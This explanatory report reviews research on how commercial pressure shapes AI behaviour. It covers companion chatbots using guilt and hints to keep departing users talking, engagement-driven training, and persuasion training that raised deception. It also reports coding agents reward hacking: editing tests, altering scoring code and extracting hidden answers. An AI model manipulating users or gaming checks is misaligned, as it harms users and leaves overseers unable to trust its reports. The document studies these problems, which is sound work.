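The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. In *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (Harvard Gazette, 2025), De Freitas said this was much higher than his team had expected. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship with the user.

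All five of these apps tried to keep users talking, as expected if they share an incentive. But the highest rate was more than four times the lowest, so the incentive cannot be the only influence. Advertising does not explain the difference, since Chai shows ads and had the lowest rate.

### Longer stays, and their cost

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated their intention to stop using the app.

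| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average extra stay | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
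| Guilt or neediness | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") worked best. It increased the number of messages users sent by up to 14 times, the researchers' main figure, but kept them talking for less than a minute and a half longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

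Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger led people to send more messages, often to object, but did not explain the extra time they stayed, and neither did enjoyment. In about three quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, users restated their wish to leave. Many still stayed polite, and one whom the chatbot had just "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

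Restraint, guilt and demands for an answer made people more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint had no detectable effect on either. Customer backlash may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one.

However, the apps' replies do not look finely tuned for profit. They used guilt more often than the hint, although guilt kept people talking for less than half as long and made them much more inclined to quit. A company that had optimised its farewells would probably have favoured the hint. But the participants had only just started using the chatbot, and guilt may work better on someone who has grown attached to it.

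### The app with no manipulative replies

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues included it as a contrast and expected to find no manipulation. They found none in 200 replies, so the app's true rate of manipulation is probably below 2%.

It is much weaker evidence about business models. If the business model made no difference, Flourish would still have had a one in six chance of coming lowest among six apps. Flourish also differs from the others in purpose and character, since a "wellness buddy" has less reason to act like a jealous lover. Replika is the closest comparison because it also offers a single supportive companion, yet 31% of its replies were manipulative. Dramatic characters therefore do not fully explain the difference, but the two apps may also differ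 in their instructions, training or underlying model.

The comparison establishes that a companion app can let users end a conversation without trying to keep them talking. Showing that revenue causes the difference would require comparing several apps of each kind, or observing one app before and after it changed how it earns money.

### How engagement enters training

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the manipulative replies came from training, developers' prompts or an unintended side effect. The companies' own papers describe several ways engagement can shape a chatbot.

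In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai described a method for making chatbots more engaging. They wrote that companies often want to optimise retention, the share of users still active after, say, 30 days. Because retention is slow to measure, the researchers trained a reward model on quicker signals. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, typically four in the early tests, and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

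Under this rule, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure. A gracious answer to a goodbye is usually the last reply, so the reward model is likely to score it low. A reply that starts with "Before you go" counts as a success whenever the user writes back to ask what the chatbot was going to say. Suppose one candidate reply in ten tries to keep the user from leaving, and the reward model always scores such replies above the others. Sending the highest-scoring of four candidates would then raise the share of these replies from 10% to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), without any change to the underlying model.

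Yet of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai gave them least often. Chai may have changed its methods by 2025, but the result is a reason not to assume that training for engagement always produces such replies. Irvine and colleagues also mention another possible cause. They had trained their chatbot on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue made it bland. Fiction contains many dramatic partings, so companion apps trained on it could learn to produce them whatever their business model.

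Meta has used engagement both to train models and to choose between them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for social characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which was "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward came from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also selected training examples using models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It then compared versions in week-long A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them.

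Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations rated its replies above its predecessor's about 71% of the time, but active users engaged 2.9% less with it. Meta concluded that it had pushed the model too hard towards a faulty score, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. The drop in engagement exposed this fault, but if characters clung to users who were saying goodbye and engagement rose, that would look like progress. Meta also ran safety checks and tracked problems such as preachiness and needless refusals, but Nie and colleagues do not list the handling of goodbyes among their main response measures or report whether the characters clung to users.

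Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, learned to say goodbye to users rather than keep them talking. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained it to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them in an A/B test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. With too much of this training, the model also began to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give a heart when they end a conversation.

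Chai and Meta both wanted to retain users, but Chai's proxy for retention penalised goodbyes, while Meta's rewarded them. A shared commercial goal may therefore not produce the same fault if companies measure progress towards it differently.

A companion chatbot's attempts to stop a user from leaving can also come from the instructions that define its character, whether product staff or users write them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with chatbots. One woman's Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Another user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from training for engagement. The company still decides whether to let characters make such threats.

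### Friendship from general assistants

General assistants earn money from many uses besides companionship, so testing them can show how far this behaviour extends. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts, with help from AI models, to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users against their intentions. The patterns included favouring the developer's own products and changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it. They tested 14 models from five companies and used three AI models as judges. On average, the models showed the targeted pattern 48% of the time.

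The rate for the "user retention" pattern was 77%. The term here means trying to become the user's friend, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. It does not mean trying to delay a goodbye. The average rate across each company's models was 97% for Meta (one model), 84% for Google, 80% for OpenAI, 79% for Mistral and 64% for Anthropic.

The fault seems common across the industry, but the scores do not closely follow commercial incentives. Anthropic's models ranged from 41% to 84%, although the same company had sold them all. Mistral 7B scored 93%, although anyone can download it and Mistral gains little if the model befriends people who run it on their own computers. Shared training data or methods could explain these scores at least as well as a wish to retain users. The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the scores do not measure how common it is in ordinary use.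 All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes ImpactBench, a newer benchmark that goes beyond the wording of single replies by simulating longer conversations and assessing their effects on people. *AI Watchdog* also cites evidence that people who recognise manipulation can still be influenced by it, so learning the tactics may not be enough to protect users.

### Assistants as companions

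Six of the 16 people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed treated a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek) as a partner. When one told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that he might stop talking to it once his life improved. The researchers sought out people in such relationships, so the interviews cannot show how common replies like this are. They also cannot show whether any company intended them, because users help shape their companions' personalities.

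The interviews also suggest how product features can deepen attachment. A Replika user grew fonder of her companion as it learned more about her. A Character.AI user's companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was while she was visiting her boyfriend. ChatGPT now has memory too, and OpenAI lets customers choose a friendlier personality for it.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that a general assistant can create the same kind of reliance as a companion app if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with personal information. Lange argues that the developer then owes the user loyalty, much as a trustee does, and has a conflict of interest if it tunes the assistant for engagement or retention. The paper is philosophical and does not measure how much developers do this.

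OpenAI rejects the comparison with companion apps. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships", though people may use it that way. OpenAI also says it prefers usefulness to time spent. This need not conflict with its goal for daily users, since people may return sooner to an assistant that lets them leave easily. The farewell experiments cannot show whether they do, because they measured behavior in the minutes after a goodbye and what people said they would do, not whether anyone returned.

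### Heavy use and harm

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab ran two studies of emotional engagement with ChatGPT. An automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions found that signs of it were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. In the other study, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day did worse on measures including loneliness and emotional dependence.

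The researchers cautioned that this link does not establish cause, because participants chose how long to spend. Suppose a fifth of people are lonely, and half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of everyone else. About 56% of heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 12% of other people, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Causation could also run both ways. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which emotional reliance keeps people using a chatbot and continued use deepens the reliance.

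Random assignment gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. In the four-week study, people assigned a more engaging voice fared no worse than those assigned a neutral voice or text. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from other people. An average over a thousand participants can easily miss serious harm to a few. If those few are heavy users, each also adds more than other users do to a company's totals of messages and time.

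## Experiments and models of competition between AI providers

The effect of commercial pressure is hard to isolate in real companies because they also differ in their data, methods and customers. Researchers can instead run experiments that vary only the goal of training, or use mathematical models to work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions. One experiment suggests that competing for an audience makes AI systems less honest, while one theory suggests that competition can give users the benefits of an aligned system even when no provider offers one.

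### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University trained models to persuade shoppers, voters and social-media users. They started with two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it. In the other tasks, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign message or a news article into a social-media post. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

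The audience was artificial too. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each read two messages about the same item, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The researchers trained the models on these reactions in two ways:

- In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote competing messages, and training made the audience's favourite more likely. The researchers discarded the rest.
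- Text feedback added a second exercise, in which the model learned to predict what each of the 20 people had written. This could teach it which parts of a message had worked.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained version for the audience's choice, while GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms.

According to the paper's abstract, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The election models' vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

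The "increase in sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points more than an even split. Nobody bought anything. The harms are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates. Some of the pairings of gains with harms combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama after text feedback. In the election figures, the gain is Llama's and the harms are Qwen's, whose own gain was 2.4%. Only the social-media figures all come from one model trained in one way.

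The table matches each gain with the deception that accompanied it. Gains are percentage points above an even split.

| Task and model | Deceptive messages before training | Gain from rejection fine-tuning | Deceptive messages after it | Gain from text feedback | Deceptive messages after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 6.3 | 2.4% | 5.9 | 2.6% |
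| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 2.4 | 7.0% | 3.0 | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 4.2 | 6.4% | 4.9 | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 5.4 | 4.0% | 7.5 | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 2.8 | 6.6% | 2.4 | 5.5% |

Populism and encouragement of harmful behaviour also rose for both models under both methods. Across the five harms, two models and two methods, harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The two exceptions involved Llama's social-media posts, which became more popular and less deceptive.

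Some of these increases are much better supported than others. The researchers ran GPT-4o's checks three times. For Qwen's social-media posts after text feedback, every run found roughly 49 deceptive posts out of 1,024, up from 17. But the 14.0% rise in Llama's deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to about 27. In two of the three runs, GPT-4o flagged the same share of pitches before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other run.

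The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience of demographic profiles (such as age, sex, education and income) in place of biographies. The trained models won about as often or more often, but harms rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased every time. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

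After training with text feedback, Qwen's rate of social-media disinformation was 4.8% with either audience, yet the reported increase was 189% with the first audience and 77% with the second. The increases differ because untrained Qwen's rate was 1.7% in the first experiment and 2.7% in the second, although no audience had yet influenced it. There is therefore better evidence that training for approval can increase deception than there is for any particular percentage.

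### What simulated audiences cannot show

Simulated shoppers never receive the product, so they cannot check sales claims against it. In one example from *Moloch's Bargain*, a trained model claimed that a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not say. A real buyer who found that it was not silicone could return the case and leave a bad review, which would make the claim less profitable. The researchers acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

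The researchers also tested one of the trained models on people. In 56.2% of 925 comparisons, participants said that Llama's pitch after training with text feedback would make them more likely to buy. The figure for the simulated audience was 55.9%. This is good evidence that the training made pitches more persuasive to people, but it does not establish that deception was the reason, because only a few pitches were deceptive. Participants also had no chance to discover a false claim after buying.

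Deception and success did not always increase together. After sales training, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social-media posts won more approval with less disinformation. The researchers compared trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the extra deception might come from further training of any kind rather than from training on what the audience preferred.

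The experiment also involved no rival companies. The competing messages in training came from the same model, so a monopolist that optimised for approval could get the same result. The experiment tests whether training on a proxy produces misalignment. The claim that competition pushes companies to train this way remains an assumption.

Models from two developers were given the same target, which is the most useful feature for judging whether misalignment has a common cause. Populism, election disinformation and encouragement of harm rose in both with the first audience, but disinformation on social media rose in one and fell in the other. The same reward can evidently produce the same fault in different models, but it does not always do so.

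A developer can also limit what its customers train for. OpenAI's service rejected the researchers' election data when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They met no comparable barrier to training for sales or engagement.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. A company that looked at average satisfaction could miss this. Most of its customers could miss it too, so competition would exert little pressure to fix it.

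### When competition can replace alignment

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* argues the opposite. In its theoretical model, a user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, without knowing some fact that determines the best choice. Several providers know more than she does, and each has its own preferences about what she does. Each commits to an AI model that responds in a fixed way. In the version closest to an ordinary purchase, the user works out how well each model would serve her, picks the best one and acts on its advice.

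The theory requires the user's interests to be close to a weighted mix of the providers' interests. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of action a when the unknown fact is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and every fact,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

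The error ε is zero if some mix matches the user's interests exactly. Nobody has to know the weights or build a mixed model.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model promotes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a model, these biases cancel out, and the average of the providers' interests matches the doctor's interests.

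Under this condition, the user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, losing at most 2ε. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no provider can gain by changing only its own model. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the user did worse than this. Any provider could then attract her by offering the model that an aligned provider would offer.
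2. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing so. Each must therefore value the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
3. Adding up the providers' values with the weights shows that the mix also values the current outcome at least as much.
4. The mix is within ε of the user's interests, so she can lose at most ε on each side of the comparison, or 2ε in total. This contradicts the first step.

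The condition could also hold because developers aim at what the user wants and miss in different directions. If their errors are independent and average zero, the paper gives a number of providers that makes the condition likely to hold:

k > (ln(2·A·Y) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

Here A is the number of possible actions, Y the number of possible facts and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With ten actions, ten facts, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 415 providers. Fewer may be enough, because the formula covers the worst case and uses equal weights, though better weights may exist. But averaging over more providers does not remove an error they all share.

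The researchers also looked for suitable mixes in data. They gave one OpenAI model the same instructions in 100 different wordings and had it judge ethical scenarios or rate films under each one. The best weighted mix had 52% lower error than the best single wording on ethics and 71% lower error on films. A simple average did worse than the best single wording on films, so the choice of weights matters. Mixes of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model did. These tests support the idea that different errors can offset each other, but they do not test commercial motives, because the first tests varied only the wording of the instructions and the polls asked about topics such as gender and climate.

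### A shared interest in engagement

Whether the theory applies to AI companies depends on how their biases are distributed. Suppose two numbers describe each party's interests, the first for how much it cares about the usefulness of the outcome and the second for how much it cares about engagement. A user who cares only about usefulness has interests (1, 0).

In one market, a provider with interests (1, −0.4) competes with another whose interests are (1, 0.6). Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give

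0.6 × (1, −0.4) + 0.4 × (1, 0.6) = (1, 0)

A mix of the two providers' interests exactly matches the user's, which are 1 for usefulness and 0 for engagement, or (1, 0), although neither provider matches them alone. A second market has more providers, with interests (1, 0.3), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.7). Each still values usefulness fully, but they all want engagement too, so any mix of their interests has an engagement value between 0.3 and 0.7 and can never equal (1, 0).

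Suppose the user can either settle a problem quickly (usefulness 0.6, engagement 0) or keep chatting about it (usefulness 0.5, engagement 1). She will keep chatting unless someone tells her that the quick option is better.

| Interests | Value of the quick option | Value of more chatting |
|---|---|---|
| User (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Provider (1, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Provider (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
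| Provider (1, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Provider (1, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Provider (1, 0.7) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the first market, the provider that dislikes engagement gains by telling her. In the second, all three providers would lose by telling her, so they can all stay silent.

The guarantee weakens gradually as the shared motive grows. If usefulness and engagement can each vary independently from 0 to 1, the closest mix in the second market puts all the weight on the (1, 0.3) provider. A constant of −0.15 then leaves an error of at most 0.15, so the user can lose up to 0.3. Adding a hundred providers that value engagement at more than 0.3 would not reduce that limit. Adding one that values it at 0.1 would reduce the limit to 0.1, and adding one that values it at or below zero would remove the loss. The user's protection therefore depends more on having a provider with a different motive than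 on having many providers.

An AI provider might prefer short conversations if it charges a flat subscription but pays for the computing behind every message, provided its customers still renew. Some engagement motives also cancel out, since OpenAI wants people to use ChatGPT instead of Gemini and Google wants the reverse. The wish for people to spend more time with AI overall does not cancel out.

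The theorem's guarantee does not apply to a market that fails the condition, but users in that market may still do well. In the theory, providers care only about what the user does and gain nothing when she chooses them. Real companies earn money when customers choose them, which gives them another reason to serve her well. If she can judge accurately, a company could win her business by offering the quick option. But if she judges an assistant by how pleasant its answers are, as some of the experiments on flattery suggest, companies have the same reason to flatter her.

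The theory and *Moloch's Bargain* differ most in what the audience knows. The simulated audience in *Moloch's Bargain* saw only the messages, while the theory's user knows how well each provider's model would serve her on average. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* acknowledges that its analysis is highly stylised and that it assumes the user draws correct conclusions from what she learns. Competing sellers could satisfy the theory's condition, since each favours its own product, and still deceive buyers who cannot check their claims.

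### Personalised models

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the theory from a single user to the many users an AI company serves, who want different things. They found that it matters whether a company can give different users different models.

The main condition is that each provider's interests split into separate pieces, one for each user's actions, and that each user's interests are close to a weighted mix of the pieces that concern her. If this condition holds and providers can personalise their models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider using the information that the relevant providers share. The reasoning from the single-user case applies to each user separately. Only some providers need to meet the condition, so the result still holds if badly misaligned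 providers enter the market.

The same condition can fail to protect anyone when there is one public model for everybody. Collina and colleagues prove this with a market of two providers and two users, here called Ann and Ben. The first provider gains 1/3 if Ann learns the truth and acts on it, but 2/3 if Ben remains uninformed and does nothing. The second provider's gains are the same with Ann and Ben swapped. A public model that informs one user informs both. A provider that reveals the truth would therefore get 1/3 instead of the 2/3 it gets when both users do nothing, so neither provider reveals anything.

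With personalised models, the first provider would inform Ann and the second would inform Ben. Both users would benefit, while each provider would get 1/3. Collina and colleagues compare this to a known result about pricing, in which companies that can offer each customer a different price lose their profits to competition.

Under a stricter condition, the public model still works in some cases. Each provider's interests must be a weighted sum of the users' interests, and one way of answering, such as revealing everything the provider knows, must be best for all users. In tests on opinion polls, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the fitting error for this condition was about 30% to 40% larger than for the weaker one. The language models were not competing for users in these tests, so the results cover only how well their opinions matched.

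The result runs against the common worry that a chatbot can use what it remembers about a user to manipulate her. In the theory, competition prevents this because she can recognise a better offer and take it. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment could not protect themselves in that way. Personalisation also does not remove the providers' shared interest in engagement. If every provider wants more of Ann's time and more of Ben's, the condition fails for both of them.

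### Why rivals may leave a fault in place

Economists have studied markets in which competition fails to correct a fault. Three of their models fit different faults in AI systems, though none was about AI. In each model, competition helps under some conditions.

The first concerns customers who like the fault. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers dislike slanted stories but also dislike stories that contradict their beliefs. Let d be the facts, b what the reader believes and s the slant that a newspaper adds. If the reader's displeasure is p·s² + q·(d + s − b)², the slant that pleases her most is

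s = q(b − d) / (p + q)

If a reader cares equally about accuracy and agreement with her beliefs, she most prefers a story halfway between the facts and those beliefs. When all readers share the same beliefs, a monopoly newspaper and two competing newspapers all choose this slant, so competition lowers the price without changing the slant. A moderate amount of flattery could survive competition among chatbots for the same reason.

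Competition works better in this model when readers disagree, because rival newspapers then slant their stories in opposite directions and someone who reads both can offset one slant against the other. Chatbots offer less of this protection because flattery adapts to the user, so two flattering chatbots will both lean towards what the user already thinks.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why companies may hide the cost of extras, such as printer ink, from customers who overlook it, even when rivals could reveal it. The same argument can be applied to an imaginary AI assistant that costs $20 a month per user to run. Half the users don't notice that it steers them into purchases, which earn the company $12 a month from each of them. Competition pushes the subscription price down to $14,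 because the purchases bring in an average of $6 per user.

Now suppose a rival removes the steering, warns everyone about it and charges $20. The warned users could switch, or they could keep paying $14 and ignore the suggestions. If ignoring them takes less than $6 worth of effort, staying is the better deal. The rival then gains no customers by warning them, so it has no reason to issue the warning.

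In general, the fault can persist when the hidden earnings from the average user exceed the dollar value of the effort needed to avoid it. Competition helps when few users are naive or when avoiding the fault is difficult. If ignoring the suggestions took $8 worth of effort, an informed user would prefer the honest assistant at $20 to one with an effective price of $22. Some companion-app tactics are easy to ignore once a user recognises them, which may protect the apps that use them. Flattery is harder to disregard, so under the model an honest rival has a better chance against it, as long as users want to avoid flattery once they know about it.

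The third explanation applies even when customers aren't naive, as long as some qualities are hard to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. A larger bonus makes this worse if both activities must fit into the same hours, and the employer may do better by paying a fixed salary.

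An AI company faces a similar choice when customers can see how quickly an agent finishes a task but not whether it took an unsafe shortcut. More competition acts like a larger bonus for speed. An employer can reduce such a bonus, but no single AI company can reduce the market's reward for speed. This model leaves out the added pressure from races to release first.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, competition helps if customers can measure both qualities, or if work on the one they can measure also improves the one they can't. The second case may apply to arithmetic, where more capable models should also be harder to talk out of a correct answer.

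Telling users about a fault such as flattery would help distinguish the first two explanations. If they like being flattered, a clear warning should change few of their choices. If they had not noticed, those who learn about the flattery should start to discount it or look for a more candid assistant. If users still cannot tell which assistant has the fault, a warning would do little until someone gave them a way to measure it.

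## Agents rewarded for finishing the task

An agent saves customers little time if they have to approve every step, so companies that sell agents compete on how long a task their systems can finish unaided. This shared target encourages reward hacking, where an agent passes the tests without doing the work, rather than flattery, which doesn't help with such a task.

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models for complex work such as software development. Software suits this training because a computer can score an agent's code by running tests on it, so developers don't have to pay people to read it.

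High scores on public tests also help sell the finished model, so a sudden rise is tempting to believe. Over one weekend, a model that the AI developer Poolside was training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether agents can fix software bugs. Its score of about 64% was enough for first place on the leaderboard. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that staff became suspicious because scores on other tests had not risen. The model had found a loophole, which Poolside closed.

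### How training rewards a pass

An automatic test checks whether the code passes, regardless of how the agent made it pass. Suppose a model tries a trick in 2% of its attempts at a hard task and works honestly in the rest. Honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, while the trick passes the tests 90% of the time without solving the task. If training keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them, the odds that it tries the trick rise by a factor of 4.5 (0.9/0.2) each round.

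| Honest success rate | Attempts using the trick at first | After one round | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 29% | 89% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real training moves in smaller steps and should also raise the honest success rate, which slows the shift toward the trick. But the pattern still explains why hard tasks are more dangerous. Training doesn't favor the trick on easy tasks, because honest work also succeeds, but on an impossible task only the trick is rewarded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. Developers who want agents that can handle longer and harder jobs have to train them on hard tasks.

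Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what OpenAI's o3 model does when human instructions conflict with what the grading program rewards. As training progressed, o3 increasingly did what the grader rewarded instead of following the instructions.

### Cheating by several developers' models

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported cheating by models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had the most examples for OpenAI's o3, which altered scoring code or found the stored answer that the scorer used to check the model's work. On a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program.

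Misunderstanding does not fully explain these attempts to cheat. After one of them, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions against cheating also made little difference on one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions, in 80% when told not to cheat, and in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

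METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way. Evidently, rewarding results need not lead someone to cheat if they have other reasons to be honest. But METR points out that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and it has occasionally caught them doing so.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) compares developers using tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so an honest agent would score zero. The researchers took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They told each agent to follow the instructions, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

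OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one version of the harder problems, which resemble real software projects, compared with 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on another version, but only 2.9% of the time on a set of short, self-contained problems, so an agent's cheating rate on one set of problems is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

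Models with similar totals cheated in different ways. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, rarely cheated. Companies that share a target can therefore produce models that cheat in different ways, and one company's models can differ greatly in how often they cheat.

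The remedies also worked better on some models than on others. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop a task and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the tests read-only worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. A customer who switched suppliers might therefore need a different safeguard.

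Instructions affected cheating more here than in METR's experiment. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1% on the short problems, but a similar change to the instructions cut it only from 66% to 54% on the harder ones. Giving the agent something else to do may work better than just asking it not to cheat, although the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models.

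Later evidence covers more models, though much of it comes from the companies themselves. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that when it blocked one route to published solutions, its agents tried to get around the block. Cheating also occurs in ordinary work. In transcripts of people using coding agents, the research organisation Transluce found agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of transcripts.

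Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, except within the Claude family, where newer models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The SpecBench study found less cheating among more capable models. These exceptions suggest that cheating doesn't inevitably rise with capability and that developers' choices affect it.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

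METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimated it from more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's ability therefore depends on how it scores attempts that involve cheating.

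| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

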